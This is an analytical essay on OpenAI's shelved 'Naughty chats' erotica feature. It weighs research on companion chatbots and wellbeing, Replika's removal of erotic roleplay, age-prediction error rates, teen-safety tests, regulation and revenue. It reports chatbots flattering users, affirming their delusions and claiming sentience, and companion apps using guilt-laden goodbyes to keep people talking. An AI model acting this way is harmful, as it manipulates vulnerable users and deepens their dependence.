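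In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), young adults in romantic relationships with chatbots mostly described the relationships as good for their wellbeing. Some who were in therapy used their AI partner for support between sessions. People who are happy in a relationship may be more willing to be interviewed about it, and participants can't know how they would have felt without theirs.

These findings can fit with the trials. A conversation with a chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening, as a phone call would, but months of such evenings may leave a person with fewer people to call. The effect also depends on what the chatbot replaces. A widower who would otherwise have watched television alone may benefit, while a student who would have gone out with friends may be worse off.

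### Whether attachment weakens judgement

Evidence for this link is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. But their three-week trial found no effect on intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a sycophantic chatbot did not increase how much users blamed the other person in a conflict.

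One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that the chatbot had helped, but that they could not tell whether its reply was right or "just the answer I wanted to hear".

A relationship with a chatbot can also change what people believe about it. In the British trial, a month with the warmer versions raised belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, although most participants still thought it was not. This could matter for dependence, because it is harder to close an app if doing so seems to hurt someone. Fang and colleagues note earlier research on Replika in which dependent users often felt that the chatbot had needs they had to meet.

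### When Replika removed erotic roleplay

The closest thing to direct evidence on erotic chat comes from Replika, a chatbot company that withdrew it. In early 2023 its paying subscribers could flirt and exchange sexual messages with their chatbots, and roughly half of its users had a chatbot as a romantic partner. On 3 February Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide. Chatbots that had previously joined in now replied "let's change the subject".

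In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) compared 12,793 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Posts containing phrases linked to poor mental health, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of the total. Moderators put up links to suicide prevention hotlines. The researchers found no comparable shift in mood at the same time in 2022, or around a different Replika update. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February get their old chatbots back.

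Sixty-three posts is a small sample, and people who were upset had more reason to post than people who didn't mind. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their work can't establish causation. Still, many users attributed the distress to the change in their posts, and at least some of them were probably right.

Losing the feature, or the character that came with it, hurt them. Free users, who had never had access to erotic roleplay, also complained that their chatbots' personalities had changed. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those whose imagined companion turned cold and rejected them scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, against 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The scenario did not mention sex, so rejection alone seems enough to cause grief.

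The researchers also surveyed 101 Replika users from Reddit. On average, they felt closer to their chatbot than to a close friend, but less close than to a close family member. Users in romantic relationships with Replika felt closer to it than those who treated it as a friend. This fits the first link in the chain, but people who already felt close to Replika may have been more likely to choose romance.

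For OpenAI, the episode is a better argument against launching erotica and then withdrawing it than against launching it at all.

### Who is vulnerable

Researchers disagree about which people are already at risk. In the MIT trial, people who had used companion chatbots before became more emotionally dependent, and people who tended to attach more strongly to others became lonelier. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that the effects of sycophancy were no stronger in people with weaker social ties. In Guangzhou, AI company was associated with the largest reduction in loneliness among people with the fewest connections.

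*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) argues that the same AI system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, so some people do better and others worse. The paper is based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, which can suggest this idea but can't test it. If the idea is right, a trial could find an average effect of zero even though the chatbot helped some participants and harmed others.

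In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose the definition and did the measuring itself. Signs this rare are also hard to count accurately, because false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false-alarm rate is low.

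Studies of companion users give much higher figures than OpenAI's. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76 per cent showed light to moderate dependence, as measured by the researchers' own questionnaire. In the Reddit community for people with AI partners, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found emotional dependency or addiction in 9.5 per cent of posts, while 71 per cent mentioned no harm, though those posts may have been about something else. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's because they come from different groups of people and use lower or different thresholds.

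### Case reports and lawsuits

Trials of a few weeks are unlikely to detect rare disasters, and ethical researchers would stop a trial that seemed to be causing one, so the evidence on such disasters comes from individual cases. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Software labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

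More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in about 21 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship, and these expressions tended to appear close to claims that the chatbot was sentient. One user repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay and pasted the same text into new conversations to preserve the chatbot's personality. Another, who had severe delusions and had declared love for the chatbot, died by suicide while exchanging messages with it.

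Logs like these can show how a crisis developed. They can show that a chatbot agreed with a delusion or failed to direct someone to help, which gives a company something specific to fix. The order of messages can also rule out some explanations, for instance if the user already had the delusion on the first day.

Researchers cannot tell from these 19 people's chat logs how often such crises happen. Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the study's researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. Finding delusions in every log therefore reveals nothing about ChatGPT's other users. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many people had similar conversations without harm, and how many would have become ill anyway. Moore and colleagues suggest that romantic messages could cause excessive use or result from it.

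The lawsuits have the same limits, and one side wrote them to win a case. In November 2025 two American organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven suits against OpenAI that included allegations of dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had already sued over their son's death, which OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused. The suits are relevant to how ChatGPT treats people in distress, but they can't be evidence about Naughty chats, which never launched.

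### The missing evidence on sex

*Erotic AI Chatbots Offer Research Opportunities for the Behavioral Sciences* (Pearson and Curtis, January 2025) presented erotic chatbots as a subject for research. Work since then has mostly described how people use these chatbots. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examined intimate roleplay on Character.AI and found that only about 5 per cent of the popular chatbots in its sample had descriptions of non-intimate relationships. Some users also rehearsed situations that had previously triggered mental health episodes, because they felt safe doing so with a chatbot.

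*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) addresses the fear about erotica most directly. It draws on accounts by people who felt hooked on sexual chats, and finds that they mainly liked getting exactly the content they wanted and exploring tastes they would have been ashamed to reveal elsewhere. Naughty chats might have offered both. But the study does not treat sexual use as a separate type of addiction, because sex can be part of several kinds of compulsive use. Like the chat logs, these accounts come from people who already had a problem.

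Larger studies tend not to capture sexual use at all. Fabes gave each Reddit post a single main topic, so a post about companionship that also described erotic roleplay counted only as companionship. In the year-long Character.AI study, 331 people were still using chatbots at the end, and 3.6 per cent of them, about a dozen, described one as a romantic or intimate partner. That is too few to compare with everyone else.

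To isolate the effect of sexual content, researchers could give adult volunteers the same chatbot, with the same warmth and memory, but let only half of them ask for explicit scenes. They would then track attachment and time spent with other people for several months. The explicit group might become more attached, as critics expect, or less attached if they used the chatbot like an erotic novel. The researchers would need a careful plan for ending the trial, since Replika's users suffered most when the company removed explicit content.

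## Whether the age check could keep minors out

OpenAI had promised erotica only to adults, so the risk to teenagers depended on how well the company could distinguish them from adults. The strings mentioned age verification without naming a method, but OpenAI was already using age prediction and direct verification by selfie or identity document. The most alarming figure in the press, 12 million minors, concerns age prediction.

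### From sign-up to selfie

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes the system, which the company began rolling out on 20 January, five weeks before the leak. Anyone who gives an age under 18 when signing up automatically gets extra safeguards. For everyone else, a model uses the stated age and other signals, such as how long the account has existed, what time of day its owner is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. By November 2026, OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also listed another signal, the general topics a person talks about.

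None of these signals is strong evidence of a user's age on its own. A nurse who works nights and a 15-year-old who can't sleep may both be typing at three in the morning, and many adults need help with algebra.

When the age-prediction model's estimate is uncertain or based on too little information, OpenAI gives the account the under-18 version of ChatGPT. In January that version already reduced exposure to graphic violence and to sexual, romantic or violent role play. An adult who is given this version by mistake can appeal through Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. If it receives a document, it checks the date of birth and compares the photograph with the selfie. Persona then sends OpenAI a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. Once an adult passes, OpenAI stops running age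 prediction on the account.

The appeal can also let minors through. A selfie without a document gives only an estimate of age based on the face, so a 17-year-old who looks older might pass, and a younger child could ask an older brother to sit in front of the camera.

An adult wrongly placed in the under-18 version notices and can complain, but a 15-year-old whom the model classifies as an adult usually has no reason to report the mistake. It then lasts until a parent steps in or the model's estimate changes, which can happen as the account builds up more history.

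### Where the 12 per cent comes from

The best-known figure about the system is that it classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. The Wall Street Journal reported this in March 2026, and other outlets repeated it with less and less context. Engadget wrote that the technology had made the error at this rate "at one point", and The Decoder wrote "at times" in *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Later that month, The Decoder gave the figure without any such qualifier in *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which made the error rate look fixed.

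The qualifier matters because OpenAI kept adjusting the model. A rate from an early trial could have been well out of date by March, while one from the live rollout would be more worrying. Engadget and The Decoder don't report when OpenAI measured the rate, on whom, or how the company knew the users' real ages. The mix of ages could change the rate a lot, since a 17-year-old's habits are probably much closer to an adult's than a 13-year-old's are.

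OpenAI told the Journal that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. As a rough guide to those standards, The Next Web reports that commercial age-verification systems are between 92 and 97 per cent accurate, according to research cited by the Oxford Internet Institute.

That range is hard to compare with the 12 per cent, because accuracy usually counts adults mistaken for minors as well as minors mistaken for adults, and most of ChatGPT's users are adults. With seven adults for every minor, a system that let everyone in would be 87.5 per cent accurate without stopping any minors. The Next Web made a related mistake when it applied a 3 per cent failure rate to all of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and arrived at "tens of millions of interactions". Most of those failures would affect adults. The number of minors let in by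 mistake would be 3 per cent of 100 million, or 3 million.

### Twelve million people, or 1.9 per cent

Press reports put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. If the system misjudged 12 per cent of them, it would have treated about 12 million minors as adults, though not all of them would have looked for erotica.

The same 12 million looks much smaller as a share of everyone the system admits. Let m be the number of minors, f the share of minors it wrongly passes, a the number of adults and t the share of adults it passes. The minors' share of admitted users is then:

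mf / (mf + at)

Suppose that ChatGPT has 700 million adult users a week, roughly what remains of the 800 million, and that the system passes an assumed 90 per cent of them. With 630 million adults and 12 million minors let through, minors would make up about 1.9 per cent of the people with access. OpenAI could then have said truthfully that more than 98 per cent of those people were adults, while critics could still have pointed to the 12 million minors among them.

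Naughty chats was a setting, so the number and share of minors using it would also depend on who switched it on. If 5 per cent of both the adults and the minors admitted by the age check did so, 600,000 minors would be using it, and their share would still be 1.9 per cent. If 20 per cent of the minors switched it on and the adult rate stayed at 5 per cent, 2.4 million minors would be using it, about 7 per cent of the setting's users. Nobody knows the real rates, because the feature never launched. I expect a curious 15-year-old would be more likely than a 50-year-old to try it, though many teenagers would never open that page of the settings.

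The calculation also applies the 12 per cent rate to every minor. A teenager who wants to get in can give a false date of birth or use a parent's account, so the rate is probably higher among those who try.

If OpenAI required stronger signs of adulthood before treating an account as an adult's, fewer minors would get through, but more adults would fail the test and have to show Persona their face or passport. The table gives three possible settings for the same 100 million minors and 700 million adults, and only the 12 per cent figure comes from reporting.

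| Minors wrongly passed | Adults passed | Minors admitted | Adults left needing an identity check | Minors' share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 90% | 12 million | 70 million | 1.9% |
| 6% | 80% | 6 million | 140 million | 1.1% |
| 3% | 60% | 3 million | 280 million | 0.7% |

In this example, moving from the first row to the second inconveniences about 12 more adults for each additional minor kept out. Moving to the third row inconveniences about 47 more adults for each additional minor. The numbers are invented, but a real system would probably show a similar pattern, because the minors who are hardest to keep out are the ones who look most like adults.

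TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that, soon after the rollout, the system was tagging some adults as teenagers. Frustrated users thought the process for correcting the mistake invaded their privacy, it said.

### Whether the figure applied to Naughty chats

The 12 million estimate assumes that age prediction alone would have opened the setting. Android Authority had guessed that the check would work roughly this way, with selfies required only from adults whom the model mistook for minors. In that case, the model's full error rate would have applied.

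OpenAI appears to have planned something stricter. Altman had promised erotica for "verified adults", and one of the strings mentioned age verification. The Decoder reports that the project appeared in ChatGPT's code as "Citron Mode", with planned age verification for users aged 18 and over. If everyone who wanted Naughty chats had needed to go through Persona, a 15-year-old whom the model took for an adult would still have had to pass a camera check. The number of minors getting in would then have depended on how often Persona made mistakes and how often minors used someone else's face or documents. The 12 per cent figure doesn't measure either.

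"Verification" could also have referred loosely to the whole system, including prediction. OpenAI shelved the feature, partly because of problems with the age check, before anyone outside the company could find out.

Requiring an age check from every user of the setting would have driven some adults elsewhere, because they would have had to identify themselves to a third-party company before getting a steamy story.

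### Mark Cuban, Jenny Kim and OpenAI's reply

Mark Cuban attacked the plan as soon as Altman announced it. "This is going to backfire. Hard," he wrote on X, as Fortune (2025) reported. Cuban argued that no parent would trust OpenAI's age gate and that parents would move their children to other chatbots. His objection was about business as much as safety. It didn't depend on the age check's true error rate, because parents can't inspect that rate and one story about a classmate might be enough to lose their trust.

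Cuban's argument assumes that parents choose their children's chatbot. Some do, and schools can block a chatbot, but many teenagers pick their own. Parents would also need to believe that a competitor was safer before moving a child to it, and some of ChatGPT's rivals already offered sexualised characters.

In comments to the BBC that Nolan quotes, the lawyer Jenny Kim of Boies Schiller Flexner accused OpenAI of "using people like guinea pigs" and asked how the company would stop children from reaching the material. OpenAI replied that it was building a system to predict users' ages, would default to the under-18 version when unsure, and would give adults ways to prove their age. Altman added that, for teenagers, ChatGPT would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom.

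In October 2025 this reply described a design, with no results to support it. OpenAI's account of the rollout three months later partly supports Kim's phrase. The company wrote that deploying age prediction "helps us learn which signals improve accuracy", which means it was improving the system on live users.

Much software improves this way, and it is hard to see how OpenAI could have trained such a model without real accounts. The harm a mistake could do while the company learns matters more. Before any launch of erotica, a minor whom the system missed lost some extra protections but stayed under the ordinary rules, as every unidentified teenager had before the system existed. If the same age check controlled an adults-only setting, a mistake would also give the minor access to explicit material. That is a good reason to test the check first, and OpenAI had put off adult mode in December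 to work on it.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explains that it is a set of settings, instructions and filters, not a separate app or model. ChatGPT applies them to accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to teenagers. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and teenagers cannot turn it off. OpenAI's rules for these accounts also forbid first-person sexual role play, even when it is neither graphic nor explicit.

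The first reviews were poor, for reasons that had little to do with sex. Tangermann (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*, described a Business Insider test in which the teenage version refused to write a school essay, then gave in after slight resistance. Tangermann complained that OpenAI had never explained how it would estimate anyone's age. That is unfair, since the company had published a list of signals in January, but parents can't tell from the list how often the estimate is wrong.

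The Youth AI Safety Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Its staff had already tested ChatGPT in July and early August, so they could repeat the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the launch. They used more than 4,000 prompts in all. On 7 October the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

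Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported failures in five key areas. Refusing explicit sexual role play was among the protections that held up. The institute's main concerns were about how ChatGPT responded to teenagers in distress. ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers in crisis to help in more than one in four of the cases where it should have. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent without triggering an alert to that parent. ChatGPT also still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it as a person, despite new rules against this.

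The testers registered some accounts as adults and then behaved as teenagers over many days. None of these accounts switched to the teenage version, even when a tester wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

These tests don't give an error rate. The testers were presumably adults, and their accounts were probably too new to show a teenager's long-term habits. The institute received parental alerts on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, so OpenAI's age model may need a longer history too. But a 14-year-old who opens a new account with a false birthday is in the same position as the testers. OpenAI had also promised to use the safer version whenever it had incomplete information, and a new account provides very little. A stated adult age seems to have been enough to keep these accounts out of the teenage version.

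In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account from inside the institute, Fowler (2026) called on OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problems. That would depend even more on the age check. Teenagers who give their real age now get the teenage version, but under an adults-only rule they would lose access to ChatGPT altogether, so more of them would have a reason to lie.

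### What OpenAI's own tests measure

OpenAI published its first tests specifically for under-18s in August 2026, in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card, or safety report that accompanies a model. It built the tests from some of the hardest real conversations, including attempts to trick the model, and scored how well the answers followed its rules for teenagers. Because the cases are unusually difficult, OpenAI warns against reading the scores as the failure rate in everyday use.

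OpenAI reported gains on sexual content for the two new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but it also noted no statistically significant differences from earlier models, so the gains could be due to chance. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported clearer progress, with Astra doing better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six under-18 categories, including sexual content and emotional reliance. The largest improvements were in eating disorders and in age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges.

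Astra's results don't apply to the other models teenagers may be using. OpenAI tests those separately, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes a section on users under 18. A teenager's protection can therefore vary by model, and free accounts don't always get the same model as paid accounts.

OpenAI also ran all of these tests with its under-18 protections in place, so the scores cover only how Astra treats users the system has already recognised as teenagers. Even a perfect score would not mean that minors mistaken for adults were protected.

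In August 2026, passing as an adult still did not give a minor access to officially sanctioned erotica. OpenAI had shelved adult mode five months earlier. It wrote that it was applying an extra filter to keep graphic erotic content from reaching ChatGPT's users, and added further restrictions for those it believed to be under 18.

### What the law required

California's SB 243 is the law that deals most directly with companion chatbots and minors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, the day before Altman's post about erotica, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. ChatGPT very probably qualifies, since many people have formed relationships with it.

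When a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 requires it to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to remind the user of this, and to take a break, at least every three hours. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. An ordinary written sex scene is neither, so the law as signed does not cover much of what Naughty chats might have produced. Because these duties depend on the company knowing that the user is a minor, they may not cover a minor whom OpenAI's model mistakes for an adult.

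Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at the same time. It would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably have sexually explicit conversations with them, with or without pictures.

eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* reported a month after the signing that OpenAI had added safeguards on sensitive topics and referrals to support services, but not the three-hour reminder. ChatGPT for Teens later included reminders that "may encourage breaks" and make clear that it is an AI tool. The word "may" makes it hard to tell whether they come as often as the law demands.

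The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how companion chatbots affect children. It ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they test their products and limit harm to minors. The inquiry was under way when Altman promised erotica only for verified adults. It is a fact-finding study and imposes no rules on chatbots, but the FTC can separately sue a company that deceives consumers. Altman's promise could have become a legal problem for OpenAI if millions of minors had got erotica too.

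In April 2026 The Next Web called Britain's exemption of written erotica from age checks a loophole. It also cited Georgetown Law research that found only seven of the 50 American states had laws explicitly covering age checks for adult text. A law can cover text without singling it out, so the count may understate the protection. But some state laws apply only if enough of a site's material is sexual. Texas's, which the Supreme Court upheld in June 2025, applies to websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, a share ChatGPT would be very unlikely to reach.

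The Next Web wanted regulators to apply the same age requirements to text and images before adult mode launched. The case for this is stronger for a chatbot than for a novel, since a chatbot responds to what a child types. But a broad rule for text would also cover libraries, fan-fiction sites and sex education, and lawmakers would have to decide what counts as explicit writing.

According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, the law in some places already requires users to verify their age before they can continue, and in Italy OpenAI uses Persona, which may ask for a selfie, an identity document or both. An Italian 15-year-old who receives that notice has to pass Persona's check even if OpenAI's prediction model has classified them as an adult.

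## How sexual chats could earn money and what would happen to the data

Many critics said OpenAI wanted erotica in ChatGPT because it needed the money. In April 2026 The Next Web wrote that a company with losses like OpenAI's introduces intimacy because it is "the stickiest product there is", the one people keep coming back to, and not out of a commitment to freedom. Becher had thought in December that the decision was probably more financial than philosophical. Matthew Bergman, whose law centre represents people suing over ChatGPT, calls this kind of business the "intimacy economy". In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), he explains that social media companies sell attention, while companion apps can also make money from the strength of a user's feelings for the product.

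OpenAI certainly needed money, but it is harder to show that sexual chats would have brought in much of it, or that money was the reason for the plan.

### The losses and the size of the market

When Altman announced erotica in October 2025, OpenAI's latest financial figures were two weeks old. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that the company had taken in about $4.3 billion in the first half of the year, 16 per cent more than in all of 2024. It was aiming for $13 billion for the full year, while using up $8.5 billion in cash. The Next Web reported that OpenAI lost $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and that its losses were projected to reach up to $143 billion before it made a profit.

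Leaked accounts later showed even larger losses. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), OpenAI had an operating loss of $8.78 billion in 2024 and $20.92 billion in 2025. The Next Web's lower figure for 2024 probably uses another measure of loss. In 2025, research and development alone cost more than the company's revenue. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, but only about 50 million, or one in 18, paid.

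Zilan Qian told O'Brien that OpenAI wasn't earning much from subscriptions and that erotica would bring "quick money". She estimated that romantic and sexual chatbots have 29 million active users, not counting Character.AI's users or people who use general chatbots this way. If all 29 million moved to ChatGPT and one in 18 took out a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would gain 1.6 million subscribers and about $390 million a year. That is 3 per cent of its 2025 revenue and less than 2 per cent of its operating loss. If all 29 million paid, the total would be about $7 billion a year, still only a third of the loss.

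People who want sexual chats may be more willing to pay than the average ChatGPT user, so the lower figure could be too low. One estimate of the companion market is also much higher. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as the source for revenue of about £1.3 billion in Britain alone in 2024, which is expected to grow by 32 per cent a year for the next four years. A linked analysis found between 46 and 91 million monthly visits from Britain to 110 companion sites. Together, these figures imply more than £1 of revenue per visit, which seems high for services that many people use free, though phone apps may account for some of the money.

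The smallest companion sites earn very little. Noé Campo, who runs one called Seewa AI from his flat in Paris, told the Bureau that nearly 400 users brought in roughly $100 a month.

### How attention becomes income

**Subscriptions** are the simplest way to earn money from sexual chats. Autonomy's *Me Myself and AI* (2025) describes how companion companies usually let anyone start chatting but reserve intimate and sexual conversations for paying users. OpenAI already sold subscriptions in early 2026, but neither Altman's announcement nor the strings in the app linked erotica to a paid plan. OpenAI might have offered it free to every verified adult.

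A company can also earn more by keeping the subscribers it has. If 5 per cent of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months and brings in $400 at $20 a month. If a feature reduces cancellations to 4 per cent, the average rises to 25 months and $500. These rates are invented, but a company might value such a feature even if it attracts no new customers. Someone who has told a chatbot about their fantasies may well hesitate to cancel, but so may someone who relies on it for work. In a December 2025 memo that Becher describes, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT's personalisation, speed and reliability.

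More use does not always bring OpenAI more profit, because the company pays for the computing behind every reply. TechSpot puts its cost of revenue, which includes running the models, at $7.5 billion in 2025. On a flat monthly fee, a person who talks to ChatGPT for 20 hours a week costs much more to serve than one who asks it a question each morning, so the subscribers who use it least are the most profitable.

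**Advertising** changes this, because a longer conversation leaves room for more ads. OpenAI began showing them to some American adults on 9 February 2026, 17 days before Android Authority's find. They appeared only on the free version and on Go, a cheap subscription, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026) reported that within six weeks the test was bringing in money at a rate of more than $100 million a year. By 31 August the rate was $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That was about 2 per cent of the company's total revenue, which Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) put at roughly $50 billion a year at the end of September.

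Some critics feared ads that exploit users' relationships with chatbots. Jacobin's *Intimate Advertising, the Next Frontier in AI Manipulation* (2025) argued that erotic features deepen dependency, and that companies can then use what a companion chatbot knows about users to shape what they want. *The Limits of Artificial Companionship* (2026), a legal article, also opposes normalizing ads in companion chatbots, because people expect intimacy and trust from these conversations.

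OpenAI's rules prohibit the most obvious forms of this. The company says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see anyone's chats. OpenAI's *Ad policies* ban ads for dating apps, sexual products and adult companion apps. According to an OpenAI help page, ads will not appear near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". Sex is not one of the examples, but the list appears to be incomplete, and few brands would want to appear beside a sex scene.

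Sexual chats could still affect ads less directly. OpenAI matches ads to the current topic and, unless the user turns this off, to past chats. Its announcement does not exclude sexual chats from that history. Someone who described a romantic fantasy on Monday might therefore see an ad for a weekend hotel on Thursday while asking about train times. This would influence the user much less than a chatbot lover recommending a perfume, but the user would be unlikely to notice it.

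Companion apps also sell extras. Dennis Colley, the Canadian developer of HereHaven, told the Bureau that his free users get unlimited messages, while paying users get longer replies and more personas. Campo described a more aggressive approach, saying, "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible." Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day and charges $12.49 or $24.99 a month. Users can choose a character's physical traits for free, but have to pay when they click "create". If users stop replying for several days, an automated system emails them about their last conversation, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

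Larger companion apps also try to keep people talking. The Bureau reports that Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps and found emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, in 37.4 per cent of the replies. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. OpenAI isn't known to have planned anything for Naughty chats like Campo's emails or paywall.

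### Ani and the "sexbot avatar"

Among large AI companies, xAI came closest to selling a companion of this kind. It added Ani, an animated character, to Grok in July 2025. O'Brien describes a character that flirts with paying subscribers, and Becher writes that xAI's companions will take off clothing when users ask. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation called for Ani's removal and described the character as "childlike", according to Nadja's *AI companions* (2025). Julie Carpenter, who researches how people relate to AI, said of Ani and its male counterpart that such systems are "built for engagement and retention".

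xAI designed Ani's look and personality to be attractive, and put the flirting behind a subscription. The strings for Naughty chats mention neither a character nor a price. The critics' account of the motive fits Ani better, because the company built the attachment into the product and charged for it.

According to 404 Media, Altman said in August 2025 that a "sexbot avatar" would "juice growth" and that he was proud of not building one. He and his critics therefore agreed that sexual features can help a chatbot grow, but they disagreed about whether OpenAI was holding back from adding them. His announcement two months later made it harder to believe that it was.

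His later assurance that OpenAI was not "usage-maxxing" is of limited help, because it was about ChatGPT's friendlier personality, not erotica, and outsiders could not check it. OpenAI could have supported it by publishing figures on how the new personality affected time spent in the app, and by committing to change the design if that time rose without benefiting users.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports Altman somewhat more than his assurance does. In March, Fidji Simo told employees that the company was pausing "side quests" to focus on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). A company that saw intimacy as its best route to profit would be unlikely to do this. Some investors also saw only a "relatively small upside" in erotica, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors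 revolt* (2026). This agrees with the rough calculation from Qian's estimate. Dina reports that OpenAI's revenue then rose by almost 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, thanks to new models, price cuts and AI agents. OpenAI achieved this growth without erotica, though it still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

None of this rules out a commercial motive in October 2025. OpenAI may have expected erotica to be lucrative and changed its mind after looking at the costs. Altman may also have sincerely believed that adults should have the choice and expected it to be good for business. Critics who wrote as if he could not have had both motives had no evidence for that.

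### Devlin's and Adler's objections

Kate Devlin, professor of AI and society at King's College London, worried about "emotional commodification", or turning people's feelings into something a company can sell, in WIRED's October 2025 article *ChatGPT's Horny Era Could Be Its Stickiest Yet*. Becher later quoted the phrase. The objection applies even if the profit is very small, because the company still earns money from lonely people's affection and has some reason to encourage it.

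But Devlin is not generally alarmed about AI companions. In Byline Times' *There's a Value in What We Produce Because We Feel* (2026), she called suicides linked to chatbots "edge" cases that companies must address, and said that millions of people use companion apps without problems. She also complained that companies keep their data from researchers, who have to rely on discussion forums and what users choose to report. Her reassurance is therefore also somewhat tentative, since people who have come to harm may not be posting.

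Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI, was more concerned with whether the company had earned the public's trust. He wrote an opinion piece for the New York Times in October 2025, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. Adler recalled that in spring 2021 his team discovered a customer's text adventure game, which ran on OpenAI's models, was producing sexual fantasies, some involving children or violent abduction. In one analysis, more than 30 per cent of players' conversations were lewd. The sexual content was introduced sometimes by players and sometimes by the AI. After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models.

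According to Adler, the team was worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, rather than about erotica itself, and it lacked the tools to manage the risk. He wanted Altman to show that this had changed. OpenAI had just published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, but Deepfake Watch quotes Adler as saying it did so "without comparison to rates from the past few months", so readers could not tell whether the problem was getting better or worse. Adler suggested regular public reports, perhaps every quarter.

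Adler also had a reason to doubt OpenAI's word. In spring 2025 the company had released and then withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that encouraged users' delusions, and it later admitted it had not tested for sycophancy. Adler estimated such a test would have cost less than $10 in computing.

Adler's argument holds up well because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Even a well-meaning company could have been wrong that it had "mitigated" the problem. Quarterly figures could have shown that ChatGPT was handling distress better in general, but not how people would respond to sexual conversations that OpenAI did not yet allow. To learn that, the company would have needed a small trial before the launch.

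His 2021 example is also relevant to the words "when you ask" in the Naughty chats strings. If the game's AI sometimes introduced sex without being asked, OpenAI could not simply assume that a newer model would wait for a request. The risk was probably smaller by 2026, though, because newer models follow instructions far better than the much older one the game used.

### What happens to a sexual message

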